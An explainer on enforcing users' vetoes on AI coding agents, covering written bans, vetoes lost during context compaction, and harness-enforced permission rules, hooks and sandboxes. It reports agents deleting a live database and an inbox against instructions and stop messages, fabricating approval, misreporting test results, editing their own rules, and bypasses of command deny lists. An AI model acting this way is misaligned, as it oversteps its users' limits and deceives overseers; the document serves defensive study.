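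With the check in place, the model still attempted forbidden changes in 26 of 72 cases, about as often as with no defence, but none went through. Across two versions of the check and a second, much smaller model, there were attempts in 65 of 167 cases, and no forbidden change was saved. Legitimate changes succeeded about as often as before. A brief pilot with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave similar results, with attempts in 15 of 24 cases and no breaches.

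The reversal between the two prompts comes from one model and six wordings of each type of request. The researchers repeated those wordings, so the cases are not independent. The check also protects only one tool, so an agent that can run shell commands could edit the settings file directly. The check's record is perfect partly because it allows no exceptions. It blocks even changes that the agent's owner requests, so the owner has to edit the file by hand, whereas a prompt could include "unless I ask you to".

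### Stating what the user has agreed to

A user can also write down what is permitted and leave the rest forbidden. Qu and colleagues tested such statements in OverEager-Bench, their benchmark of overeager actions. They prepared 76 tasks for Claude Code in two versions, identical except that one lacked a block of text headed "Scope of consent". Removing the block raised the rate of overeager actions from 0.0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

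The benefit may be much smaller in general. The researchers picked these tasks by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the prompt, the files and the distractions, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 percent of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8 percent of those with an explicit one. Chance could easily produce that gap. In one run with an explicit limit, GLM-4.6 deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company needed for compliance, because it misidentified both as leftovers.

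The product around the model mattered more than the model. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, confirmed this but produced a surprisingly different ranking.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | SNARE, average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
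| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 36.2% |

The first three columns of figures come from OverEager-Bench. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56 percent of the explained variation, the model for 21 percent and the combination of the two for the rest. But OpenHands went from the lowest rate to the highest.

SNARE's method is probably part of the reason. It concentrates its runs on the kinds of scenario that most often cause trouble, adds small nudges towards overstepping and counts any file the agent adds or deletes without being asked. Qu and colleagues' earlier explanation for OpenHands' low rate was also shaky. They credited OpenHands' practice of asking before continuing, but they had switched off its confirmation prompts for the test.

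Neither benchmark therefore shows which product is safest. But each product puts its own system prompt and tool descriptions around the user's veto, so wording that works in one may fail in another.

### Hiding the forbidden tools

A model reads descriptions of the tools it can use, and a harness can leave out the forbidden ones. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a written ban. In each of 200 tasks, an agent with one role, such as analytics, received a request that tempted it to use another department's tools, such as payment tools. With every tool visible and no written ban, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 percent of tasks.

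Next, Uppala added a system prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. The rate fell to 4.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a separate program removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was zero by design. The program also checks each call, in case the model names a tool it was never shown.

This comparison puts the written ban at a disadvantage, because the models had to call a tool and could not decline. Uppala also ran a test without that requirement, using 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99 percent of cases, whether it had the written ban or the filtered list. Qwen called no tool in 35 percent of cases with the ban and 86 percent with the filtered list, and Llama called none in 13 percent and 29 percent, respectively. Hiding tools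 helped the two small open models a good deal, but it made little difference to the better-trained Haiku when it was free to decline.

A written list also takes up space in every request. Uppala estimates that 500 tools would need about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Filtering out forbidden tools shortens the list, but it suits only vetoes that cover a whole tool. A developer can remove a refund tool, but removing a coding agent's shell to stop it from pushing code would also stop it from running tests.

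### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes, but the agent had it only as written instructions, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the live data. It deleted 1,206 records about executives and more than 1,196 about companies, according to the incident report that Qu and colleagues cite.

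Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored the freeze and had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation afterward without any record of why it acted. The agent had also written that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing anything. Both measures enforce the limit in software, so it no longer depends on how the agent interprets an instruction. Written instructions also failed to prevent a similar loss at the company PocketOS in 2026.

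### The case for and against writing it down

A written veto is the easiest kind to impose. It takes seconds, requires no technical knowledge and works in any product that lets the user type. It can also include conditions and reasons. If a programmer writes "don't push until I review, because the client can see that branch", the model can work out that it also shouldn't put the same files in the client's shared folder, which a rule that blocks only the push command wouldn't prevent.

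Written bans often work, too. Lim and Neo added one to a project file, and it stopped two of their three models from getting around a write-protected file. The best models in the IH-Benchmark, which newer ones have since replaced, followed nearly every rule.

Supporters can add that capable agents seldom attempt forbidden actions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three coding agents with their permission prompts off and a gate in place to block forbidden requests. The agents met temptations such as a destructive shortcut and a planted instruction, but they tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 steps, 3 without a file of rules and 2 with one. They were nearly as restrained without the file, and the numbers are too small to show whether it helped.

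The main argument against relying on written vetoes is that their failures follow a pattern. If models broke them at random, users could reduce the risk by repeating them. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiment, a veto failed when the request used different vocabulary, and users can't predict how they will phrase a request three weeks from now. Naming both the action and its effect, as in "don't run git push or make my changes visible to anyone else in any other way", is a sensible precaution, but some requests will still get past it.

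Uppala concludes that software should enforce any safety property that would otherwise depend on a model's compliance. That goes too far for vetoes that only a reader can interpret, such as "don't annoy my landlord". The conclusion is much more persuasive when one breach would do lasting damage, such as the loss of the only copy of a database.

### Keeping written vetoes in order

Instruction files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* notes. Some researchers call the result "context rot". A ban on editing a folder stops working when someone renames the folder, and a ban that is no longer needed makes the agent refuse useful work. Outdated descriptions can also lead an agent to trust the instruction file over the code, a problem that *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) addresses.

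The rules in a file can conflict even when the file is short. Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word file. One rule called for idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid errors such as charging a customer twice. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for these keys. Three agents followed the second rule, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed.

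Codex scored 100 percent with a neutral file of the same length, so the content of the rules caused the drop. Dhuri discovered the clash only through the tests. Vetoes can collide in the same way. A project file might contain both "back up your work to the server every hour" and "don't push until I review", written months apart by different people, and agents would differ in which they followed.

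When the model changes, every important veto should be tested again with requests worded differently from the veto. Testing ten vetoes with four phrasings each, and 20 runs per phrasing, takes 800 runs for one model in one product. Few individual users will do this, so most rely on tests by whoever built the product.

It can be hard to know which model is running. Dhuri had registered a model for Codex in advance, but the command that started the agent didn't specify it, so Codex used its default, GPT-6.1 Sol. The harness needs checking as well. Hossain and Mahmud found that, after the first step of each turn, their platform had been placing the user's message after the actions the agent took in response. In 23 of 36 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 said the change had been made before the user asked for it. The conversation logs looked normal, and the researchers found the error only when they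 recorded exactly what the harness sent to the model.

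## How written vetoes are lost when a conversation is summarised

When a long task fills the context window, the harness condenses the conversation into a summary. If the summary omits a veto the user typed into the chat, the agent carries on as though the user had never objected.

### How compaction works

1. **Trigger.** The harness, or the model company's servers, counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction at a set threshold. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud, the default is 150,000 tokens, according to AWS's *Compaction*. Many coding agents wait until the window is 90 to 95 percent full.
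2. **Summary.** A model, usually the one doing the task, reads the conversation along with a prompt that tells it what to write down.
3. **Replacement.** The summary takes the place of what came before. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* describes, the server drops every message before the summary, and the model continues from there.

The original messages may still exist after a conversation is summarised. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps the full history on disk and changes only the model's input. But a veto saved on disk has no effect on the model unless it is also in that input.

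Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summarising shrank conversations of 100,000 tokens about 182-fold on average, to a few hundred tokens. Conversations a tenth as long produced summaries of about the same length. A longer session therefore leaves less room in the summary for each sentence, including the user's veto.

The summary prompt also affects whether a veto is kept. Anthropic's default prompt aims at continuity and lists the state of the work, the next steps and what the model has learned, but it doesn't mention the user's rules. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, but summaries written with it often leave out the user's rules too.

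A summary can easily omit a ban because obeying it produces nothing to report. Suppose a programmer writes "don't push until I review" and the agent spends three hours fixing a bug. An accurate summary might record that the bug is fixed, the tests pass and the branch is ready to push, without mentioning the ban. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a model writing a summary favours what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the ban. The agent can recover many other omitted details by rereading its files, but the ban may exist only in the conversation.

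### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her real email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting email in bulk.

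Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to delete old messages. She finally ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

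Yue thought the large inbox had triggered compaction, which lost her instruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her. It fits the sequence of events, but a leftover "be proactive" instruction is another possible cause. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she wrote afterwards that she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why her stop messages failed, since she sent them after the agent had started deleting emails. Whether a stop order reaches a running agent is a separate problem.

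Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Yue called the incident a rookie mistake. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the instruction only in the chat. Afterwards the agent wrote the instruction into its memory file as a permanent rule.

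### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a similar situation to test whether compaction alone could cause such deletions. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and set compaction to start at 100,000. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and used OpenClaw's summary prompt. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". A script then sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which approved a deletion.

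The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the veto, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these sessions, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

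The summary kept the veto in only 25 of the 100 sessions. A deletion followed in 28 of the 75 sessions where the veto was lost (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8 percent). Losing the veto therefore explains most of the deletions. However, the 100 sessions came from only 20 independent summaries, each continued five times with different wording, and just 5 of those summaries kept the veto. The true overall deletion rate could be well above or below the observed 30 percent.

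### How much survives a summary

Wang and colleagues also created a broader test suite called ConPACT. They inserted one of 15 user instructions, such as a ban on sending email, into long chat, tool-use and research conversations. A second model then judged whether the compacted text still contained the instruction, and found that it did in an average of 17 percent of cases.

That average covers very different methods. Two don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other removes words it scores as unimportant. Both lost almost everything. Four setups with open models retained about 9 percent on average. GPT-5.4-mini retained about 50 percent, but its results ranged from 7 to 98 percent depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation. The chat conversations were also unusually hard because each was assembled from more than a hundred separate exchanges.

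A user can slightly improve the chance that a summary keeps a rule. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of tool-use conversations retained 36 percent of instructions from the user's first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before the summary. People tend to state their rules at the start, where retention was lowest. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24 to 38 percent. Repeating the rule also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

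A summary may mention a rule without the model following it, so Wang and colleagues also tested behaviour. After each conversation they posed a situation with two possible responses, one of which broke the rule. A model that has never seen the rule will pick the permitted response about half the time. To correct for this, the researchers calculated effective retention:

**effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) ÷ (compliance with the rule added after the summary − compliance without the rule)**

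An effective retention of 1 means compaction left the rule as influential as if the user had just stated it, and 0 means the rule no longer had any effect. In one setup, compliance was 46.1 percent without the rule, 58.5 percent after compaction and 98.3 percent with the rule added after the summary. Effective retention was therefore (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 ÷ 52.2, or 23.8 percent. The raw figure of 58.5 percent greatly overstates how much of the rule's influence survived the summary.

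The table shows this example next to a more realistic test, in which the model wrote its own responses and tool calls. That test used six of the 15 rules.

| Text the model received | Compliance, two-choice questions | Compliance, free responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation without the rule | 46.1% | 27.8% |
| Full conversation with the rule at the start | 65.1% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the conversation with the rule | 58.5% | 31.8% |
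| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.3% | 99.7% |

The second row shows that compaction caused only part of the loss. On the two-choice questions, the same formula gives only 36 percent for the full conversation, so the rule had already lost most of its influence by being 100,000 tokens back. Compaction then removed about a third of what remained. In the free responses, however, the full conversation scores 63 percent and the summary 5.5 percent, so compaction did most of the harm when the model could act as an agent normally does.

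### Which rules disappear

Chen studied the same problem with seven models and nine rules. Each session began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that would break the rule. For instance, a company bans email to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer.

No model broke a rule while the whole conversation was visible. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30 percent of sessions, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. In a subset of sessions with compacted text, the models never broke a rule that survived compaction, but they broke 38 percent of those that disappeared. Some of these sessions contained planted text meant to make the summariser omit the rule. Chen found that such text can work even on models that otherwise preserve rules.

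Summarising the conversation mainly harmed compliance with local rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on outside email. It did very little harm to compliance with the safety norms that models learn in training. Most user vetoes resemble the local rules.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke local rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries but in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 percent with its own summaries to 13 percent with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A developer who uses a cheaper model to write the summaries may therefore cause an otherwise careful agent to break more rules.

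Chen's agents never broke a rule that survived summarisation, but the agent in the inbox experiment sometimes did. Session length may explain the difference, because Chen's sessions ended with a single tool call, while the inbox agent could continue for hundreds of turns and had many chances to break a rule.

### Stronger models on longer tasks

Salle and colleagues tested frontier models on work that takes hours, including reproducing machine-learning papers and rebuilding a program from scratch. They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times per run on average at the lowest. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, whose score for reproducing papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted most often.

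The summaries lost rules, but the task scores did not show it. The programming task had three rules, against copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that was not original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each summary builds on the last and a rule dropped once stays lost. That probably explains part of the rise, but the mix of models also changes. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The two GPT models also summarised far more often, so they produced most of the later summaries and would raise the average even if no individual model got worse.

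The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because agents that cheated had started before their first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule may also have less reason to write it down. The evidence that lost rules change behaviour comes from more artificial tests by Wang and colleagues and by Chen.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 recorded coding sessions in which real users had stated 269 constraints. The summaries retained 81 percent of them, compared with 17 percent in ConPACT. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the instructions inserted in ConPACT had little to do with the surrounding conversation. In the real sessions, more than a third of the constraints described a feature the user wanted built, and the summaries lost only 6.2 percent of those.

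The summaries lost 36.8 percent of the constraints on what the agent should leave alone and 35.9 percent of those on how it should work. Both rates are nearly six times the rate for features. The sample is small, and a judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5 percent instead of 19 percent. Still, for someone who tells a coding agent to leave a folder alone, a loss rate of about one in three is probably a better guide than ConPACT's average, at least for models of that generation.

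### Keeping a veto through compaction

Developers can improve the summary or keep the veto out of the summariser's hands altogether. The second approach works much better.

| Repair | Added cost | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the summariser to preserve all user rules | One or two sentences in the prompt | Retention in chats rose from 1 to 25 percent with one model and from 3 to 38 percent with another | Most rules still disappear |
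| Put the rule in a system message that the harness preserves | The length of the rule | No rise in violations | Users often can't edit it |
| Pin the rule, so the harness adds it again after each compaction | About 47 tokens | No violations in the main test | Someone must pick out the rule |
| Extract rules automatically and add them to the summary | A call to a small model for each user message | 90 to 95 percent retained | It can miss a rule or keep an expired one |

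The first and last rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the other two from Chen.

Changing the summary prompt is the easiest fix to try, but it can backfire. According to AWS's documentation, custom instructions in Anthropic's system replace the default prompt entirely. A developer who writes only "preserve every user rule" would lose the default instruction to record the state of the work.

Some harnesses never summarise the system message. In Chen's comparison, compaction caused no additional violations of a rule stored there. Violations of the same rule rose by 50 percentage points when it was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool result. Yue's agent adopted a memory file as its fix, which protects a veto only if the harness reloads the file after compaction. If the agent read the file once, early in the conversation, the summariser can drop its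 contents like any other text.

With pinning, the harness stores the exact words of the rule outside the conversation and inserts them after every summary. The rule's 47 tokens take up less than half a percent of a 10,000-token conversation, and ten such rules would take up about 0.3 percent of a conversation at the 150,000-token default. Pinning did not make agents overcautious in Chen's tests. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was left unpinned in the full conversation.

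Pinning needs a list of rules, and users don't label their vetoes. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to the summary. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

Extraction was least reliable for rules about actions, which include most vetoes, though it still caught 88 percent of these rules. The small model also had instructions to skip anything that applied only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. "Don't push until I review" could be read either as applying only to the current task or as a lasting rule. The harness also needs a way to remove the rule from the list after the review, or the agent will keep refusing to push.

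A model that extracts the user's rules can be misled if it also reads web pages or files. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose collecting rules only from trusted user messages, before the agent reads any outside material. After each compaction, a model would check the summary for every rule, and ordinary code would block or repair the summary if any were missing. The harness must be able to read the summary for this to work. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that returns the condensed conversation encrypted, so neither the user nor the harness can check it for a veto.

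If a harness has none of these repairs, the user can restate the veto after a compaction, as long as the product shows when one has happened. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that boundaries stated in conversation can be lost during compaction.

Even a perfectly preserved veto is only text that the model reads. In Chen's hardest test, a forged notice that a pinned rule no longer applied led agents to break it in 17 percent of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced this to 10 percent. In the inbox experiment, the deletion tool carried out every call it received, including those in the 13 sessions where the user had just repeated the veto.

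## Permission rules enforced by the harness

A permission rule could have stopped the inbox agent's deletions. The harness checks each tool call against the rules in its settings files, and the result does not depend on the length of the conversation or what the model has concluded. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file affect what Claude tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

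### One tool call, step by step

Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules. Each rule names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses, where an asterisk stands for any text. The tool that runs shell commands is called Bash. A programmer who wants to be asked before every push can add this ask rule to the settings:

```json
{ "permissions": { "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"] } }
```

A deny rule forbids pushing altogether:

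```json
{ "permissions": { "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"] } }
```

Suppose the agent has fixed a bug and requests `npm test && git push origin main`, which runs the tests and pushes the changes if they pass. Claude Code handles the request in this order.

1. It splits the line into two commands. It also strips some common prefixes, such as one that limits how long a command may run, so that the rules apply to the command underneath.
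2. It looks for a deny rule. If either command matches one, Claude Code refuses the whole line, including the tests.
3. It looks for an ask rule. If either command matches one, the user gets a prompt, even if an allow rule also matches.
4. It looks for allow rules. The line runs without a question only if every command in it matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands.
5. If no rule has settled the matter, the permission mode does. Manual mode asks the user, auto mode sends the call to the classifier, and a mode called dontAsk refuses it.

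The first matching rule in this order applies, even if a later one is more specific. If an organisation denies every command for Amazon's cloud with `Bash(aws *)`, a rule allowing one harmless listing command has no effect. A user therefore can't express "never push, except to my drafts branch" as a broad deny rule plus a narrow allow rule, and must either write a deny rule that covers only the unwanted pushes or use an ask rule and approve the exceptions one by one.

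Deny rules also match file paths more broadly than allow rules do. If a path leads to a file through a link, a deny rule applies when either the path or the file matches, while an allow rule needs both to match. A deny rule for a folder called `secrets` covers folders of that name at any depth below the current folder, while the equivalent allow rule covers only the one directly inside it.

A deny rule is not always final. A user can add an exception to a list of denied files, for example to block every `.env` file except a sample, but the exception works only on rules from the same source. Mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code, can also approve a call that a deny rule would block, if the machine has no managed settings and the session isn't using a Team or Enterprise login. The user has to install the mod, so anyone who relies on a deny rule has reason to check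 which mods are present.

### Removing a tool or blocking some of its uses

A deny rule that contains only a tool's name, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context. This lowers the attempt rate because the model isn't told that it can run commands. A rule with a pattern, such as `Bash(git push *)`, leaves the tool in the context, and Claude Code refuses matching calls when the model makes them. This mainly stops attempts from becoming breaches.

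"Never write to my landlord" rules out only some uses of an email tool, so it needs a pattern, which is hard to write. Claude Code can compare one field of a tool call with a fixed value, so a rule could in principle block any message to the landlord's address. If the tool comes from an outside service, the user has to supply that rule when starting Claude Code, because it is ignored in a settings file. The field must also hold a single value, so the rule can't check a tool that takes a list of recipients. The rule also wouldn't block messages to a second address the landlord uses.

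### An ask rule, a deny rule and a sentence compared

Anthropic compares three ways to set a boundary in auto mode. The last column of the table shows how each one handles "don't push until I review" once the review is over.

| Boundary | What happens in auto mode | What can lift it | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rule | Claude Code always prompts, and the classifier can't approve the action instead | The user's "yes" to each push | The user approves the push |
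| Deny rule | Claude Code blocks the action before the classifier sees it | A change to the settings; the user's intent in conversation has no effect | The user has to remove the rule |
| Sentence in conversation | The classifier blocks matching actions | A later message from the user, or a compaction that loses the sentence | The user tells the agent that the review is done |

The ask rule fits this instruction best. It prompts the programmer for approval when the agent tries to push, and compaction can't remove it. However, it can't check whether the review took place, and it keeps prompting on every later push. It also gives no protection if the programmer approves by habit, as many users do. A deny rule avoids that risk but is poorly suited to a ban that should end this afternoon.

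A written instruction in the prompt conveys the most about what the user wants, but it gives the weakest guarantee that the agent will comply. Anthropic recommends an ask or deny rule for any restriction that has to last. A user can also use both, so that the instruction makes the agent less likely to try a forbidden action and the rule stops it if it does.

Deny and ask rules also work outside auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code runs nearly everything without asking in bypassPermissions mode, but deny rules still apply and ask rules still prompt the user.

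### What a command rule cannot see

A Bash rule compares a pattern with the text of the command the model wrote, not with what the command does once it is running. The same program can start in more than one way, and a script can do things that don't appear in the line that launches it. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, file rules cover Claude's own file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises as reading or writing files, but not a program that opens files by itself.

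Other products share this weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

Those percentages come from deliberate bypass attempts, so they don't estimate how often an agent gets past a rule during ordinary work. An overeager agent that pushes because a push is the normal next step will probably type the normal command, and the rule will catch it. The rule is weaker against an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle, like the one in Anthropic's log that looked for other access tokens after a login error, and against a prompt injection whose author planned for such rules.

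### Hooks and sandboxes

A hook is a user's program that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in the agent loop. Anthropic describes a PreToolUse hook, which receives each proposed tool call before the call runs. The hook can return a refusal with a reason, and Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the reason to the model.

Because a hook can be ordinary code, it can check things that a pattern can't. A programmer could write one that blocks a push unless a colleague has approved the latest version of the code. That would come closer to enforcing "until I review" than any fixed rule.

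If the hook returns no decision, the harness still checks the call against the permission rules. Deny and ask rules still apply even if the hook approves the call. A hook's refusal overrides allow rules, so a user can allow all shell commands and use a hook to reject a few of them.

A hook can fail without blocking the agent's call. Some hooks call a tool on another server, and if that tool returns an error or the server isn't connected, Claude Code goes ahead with the agent's call. The filter that decides whether to start a hook for a given command is also best-effort, so Anthropic recommends permission rules for a firm ban.

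In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a command and any process it starts can reach, regardless of the command's text. Anthropic notes that these limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials, but can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The list of approved network addresses starts empty.

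A sandbox enforces "don't change anything outside this folder" well but "don't push" poorly. At first, a push to GitHub normally needs a decision from the user or the classifier, because GitHub's address isn't on the approved list. Once the user approves the address so that the agent can download code, the sandbox also allows pushes, since by default it checks only the address, not the content. In Claude Code's web version, Anthropic covers this gap with the separate service that checks each push.

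Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools and the user's hooks run outside it, and Anthropic does not consider it sufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Other defaults weaken it further:

- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. A setting makes it refuse to start instead.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A rule that someone wrote to avoid a prompt can therefore lift the sandbox too. Another setting turns these retries off.
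- The sandbox replaces a general ask rule. A user who has asked to be consulted before every shell command stops getting prompts for most sandboxed ones, except in plan mode, where the agent only proposes changes. A specific rule such as `Bash(git push *)` still produces a prompt.

### Codex and other frameworks

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask before acting. In the usual setup, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder, but it has no network access and asks before going beyond these limits. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo.

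These defaults give the running example a different outcome in each product. A push needs the network, so Codex has to ask first even if the programmer never mentioned pushing. Claude Code's auto mode allows an ordinary push unless the programmer has forbidden it. But Codex's protection is only a side effect of its network restriction. If the programmer turns on network access so that the agent can install packages, the network is no longer a reason to ask before pushing.

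OpenAI lists three common approval policies for Codex. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never`, it doesn't ask at all. A more detailed policy can send some kinds of approval request to the user and automatically reject others.

Codex also asks before it uses a connected tool whose description marks it as destructive. Many such tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking agents to outside services. A tool that deletes records but isn't marked as destructive could bypass this check. MCP's specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but the protocol can't enforce this, and each application has to build its own approval prompt.

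Developers who build their own agents often use a library such as LangGraph or OpenAI's Agents SDK. Both can pause an agent before a tool call, save its state and continue after a person has answered. The developer chooses which calls need approval, and an ordinary unmarked tool runs without it. The harness therefore enforces a user's "ask me first" only if the developer planned for it.

The frameworks differ most when nobody is there to answer.

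| Setup | What runs without a question | What happens when nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, dontAsk mode | Actions with an allow rule, read-only commands and calls that a hook approves | Claude Code refuses everything else, including calls that match an ask rule |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Whatever the rules allow or the classifier passes | A blocked action doesn't run, and the agent carries on with other work |
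| Claude Code, bypassPermissions mode | Nearly everything | Deny rules still hold, and Claude Code refuses the few calls that would need a prompt |
| Codex, `never` policy with the sandbox on | Whatever the sandbox permits | The agent has to work within the sandbox |
| Codex, full access | Everything | No sandbox or approval prompt remains |
| LangGraph or Agents SDK | Every call that the developer hasn't marked | The run stays paused until someone answers |

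In an unattended Claude Code run, an ask rule blocks the action because nobody is there to approve it. That is the safer way to interpret "check with me first", though someone who starts a job overnight may find in the morning that the agent skipped the last step. If the run pauses instead, it can resume at the same step once the user answers, but all the work that depends on that step has to wait.

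### Who may write the rules

Claude Code combines permission rules from several levels. A user has personal settings, a project's repository can include settings for everyone who works on it, and an organisation's administrators can deploy managed settings that users can't override. If any level denies an action, no other level can allow it. A programmer's personal ban on pushing therefore holds even in a project that allows pushes, and the programmer can't lift a ban set by the organisation. Administrators can also make managed settings the only source of permission rules, which would presumably disable the programmer's own bans.

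A repository is a less trustworthy source, because a stranger may have written it. If its settings could grant permissions on their own, a user could lose a veto just by opening a downloaded project. Claude Code therefore applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules without that step, because they can only restrict the agent. A project's settings also can't start a session in auto or bypassPermissions mode. The classifier ignores any settings for it in project files, since a repository or an automated build could otherwise add its own allow rules.

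Code enforces a rule more reliably than a model does, but these protections have had bugs. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has since fixed. One could let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog, and the other let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. At the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

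The agent also must not be able to edit the rules, which the Dispach agent did. Claude Code protects a list of files and folders, including the `.claude` folder that holds project settings, and ordinary allow rules can't approve changes to them. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about the change. In auto mode it sends the change to the classifier, and in dontAsk mode it blocks the change. Asking Claude in the chat to switch to a looser mode doesn't work.

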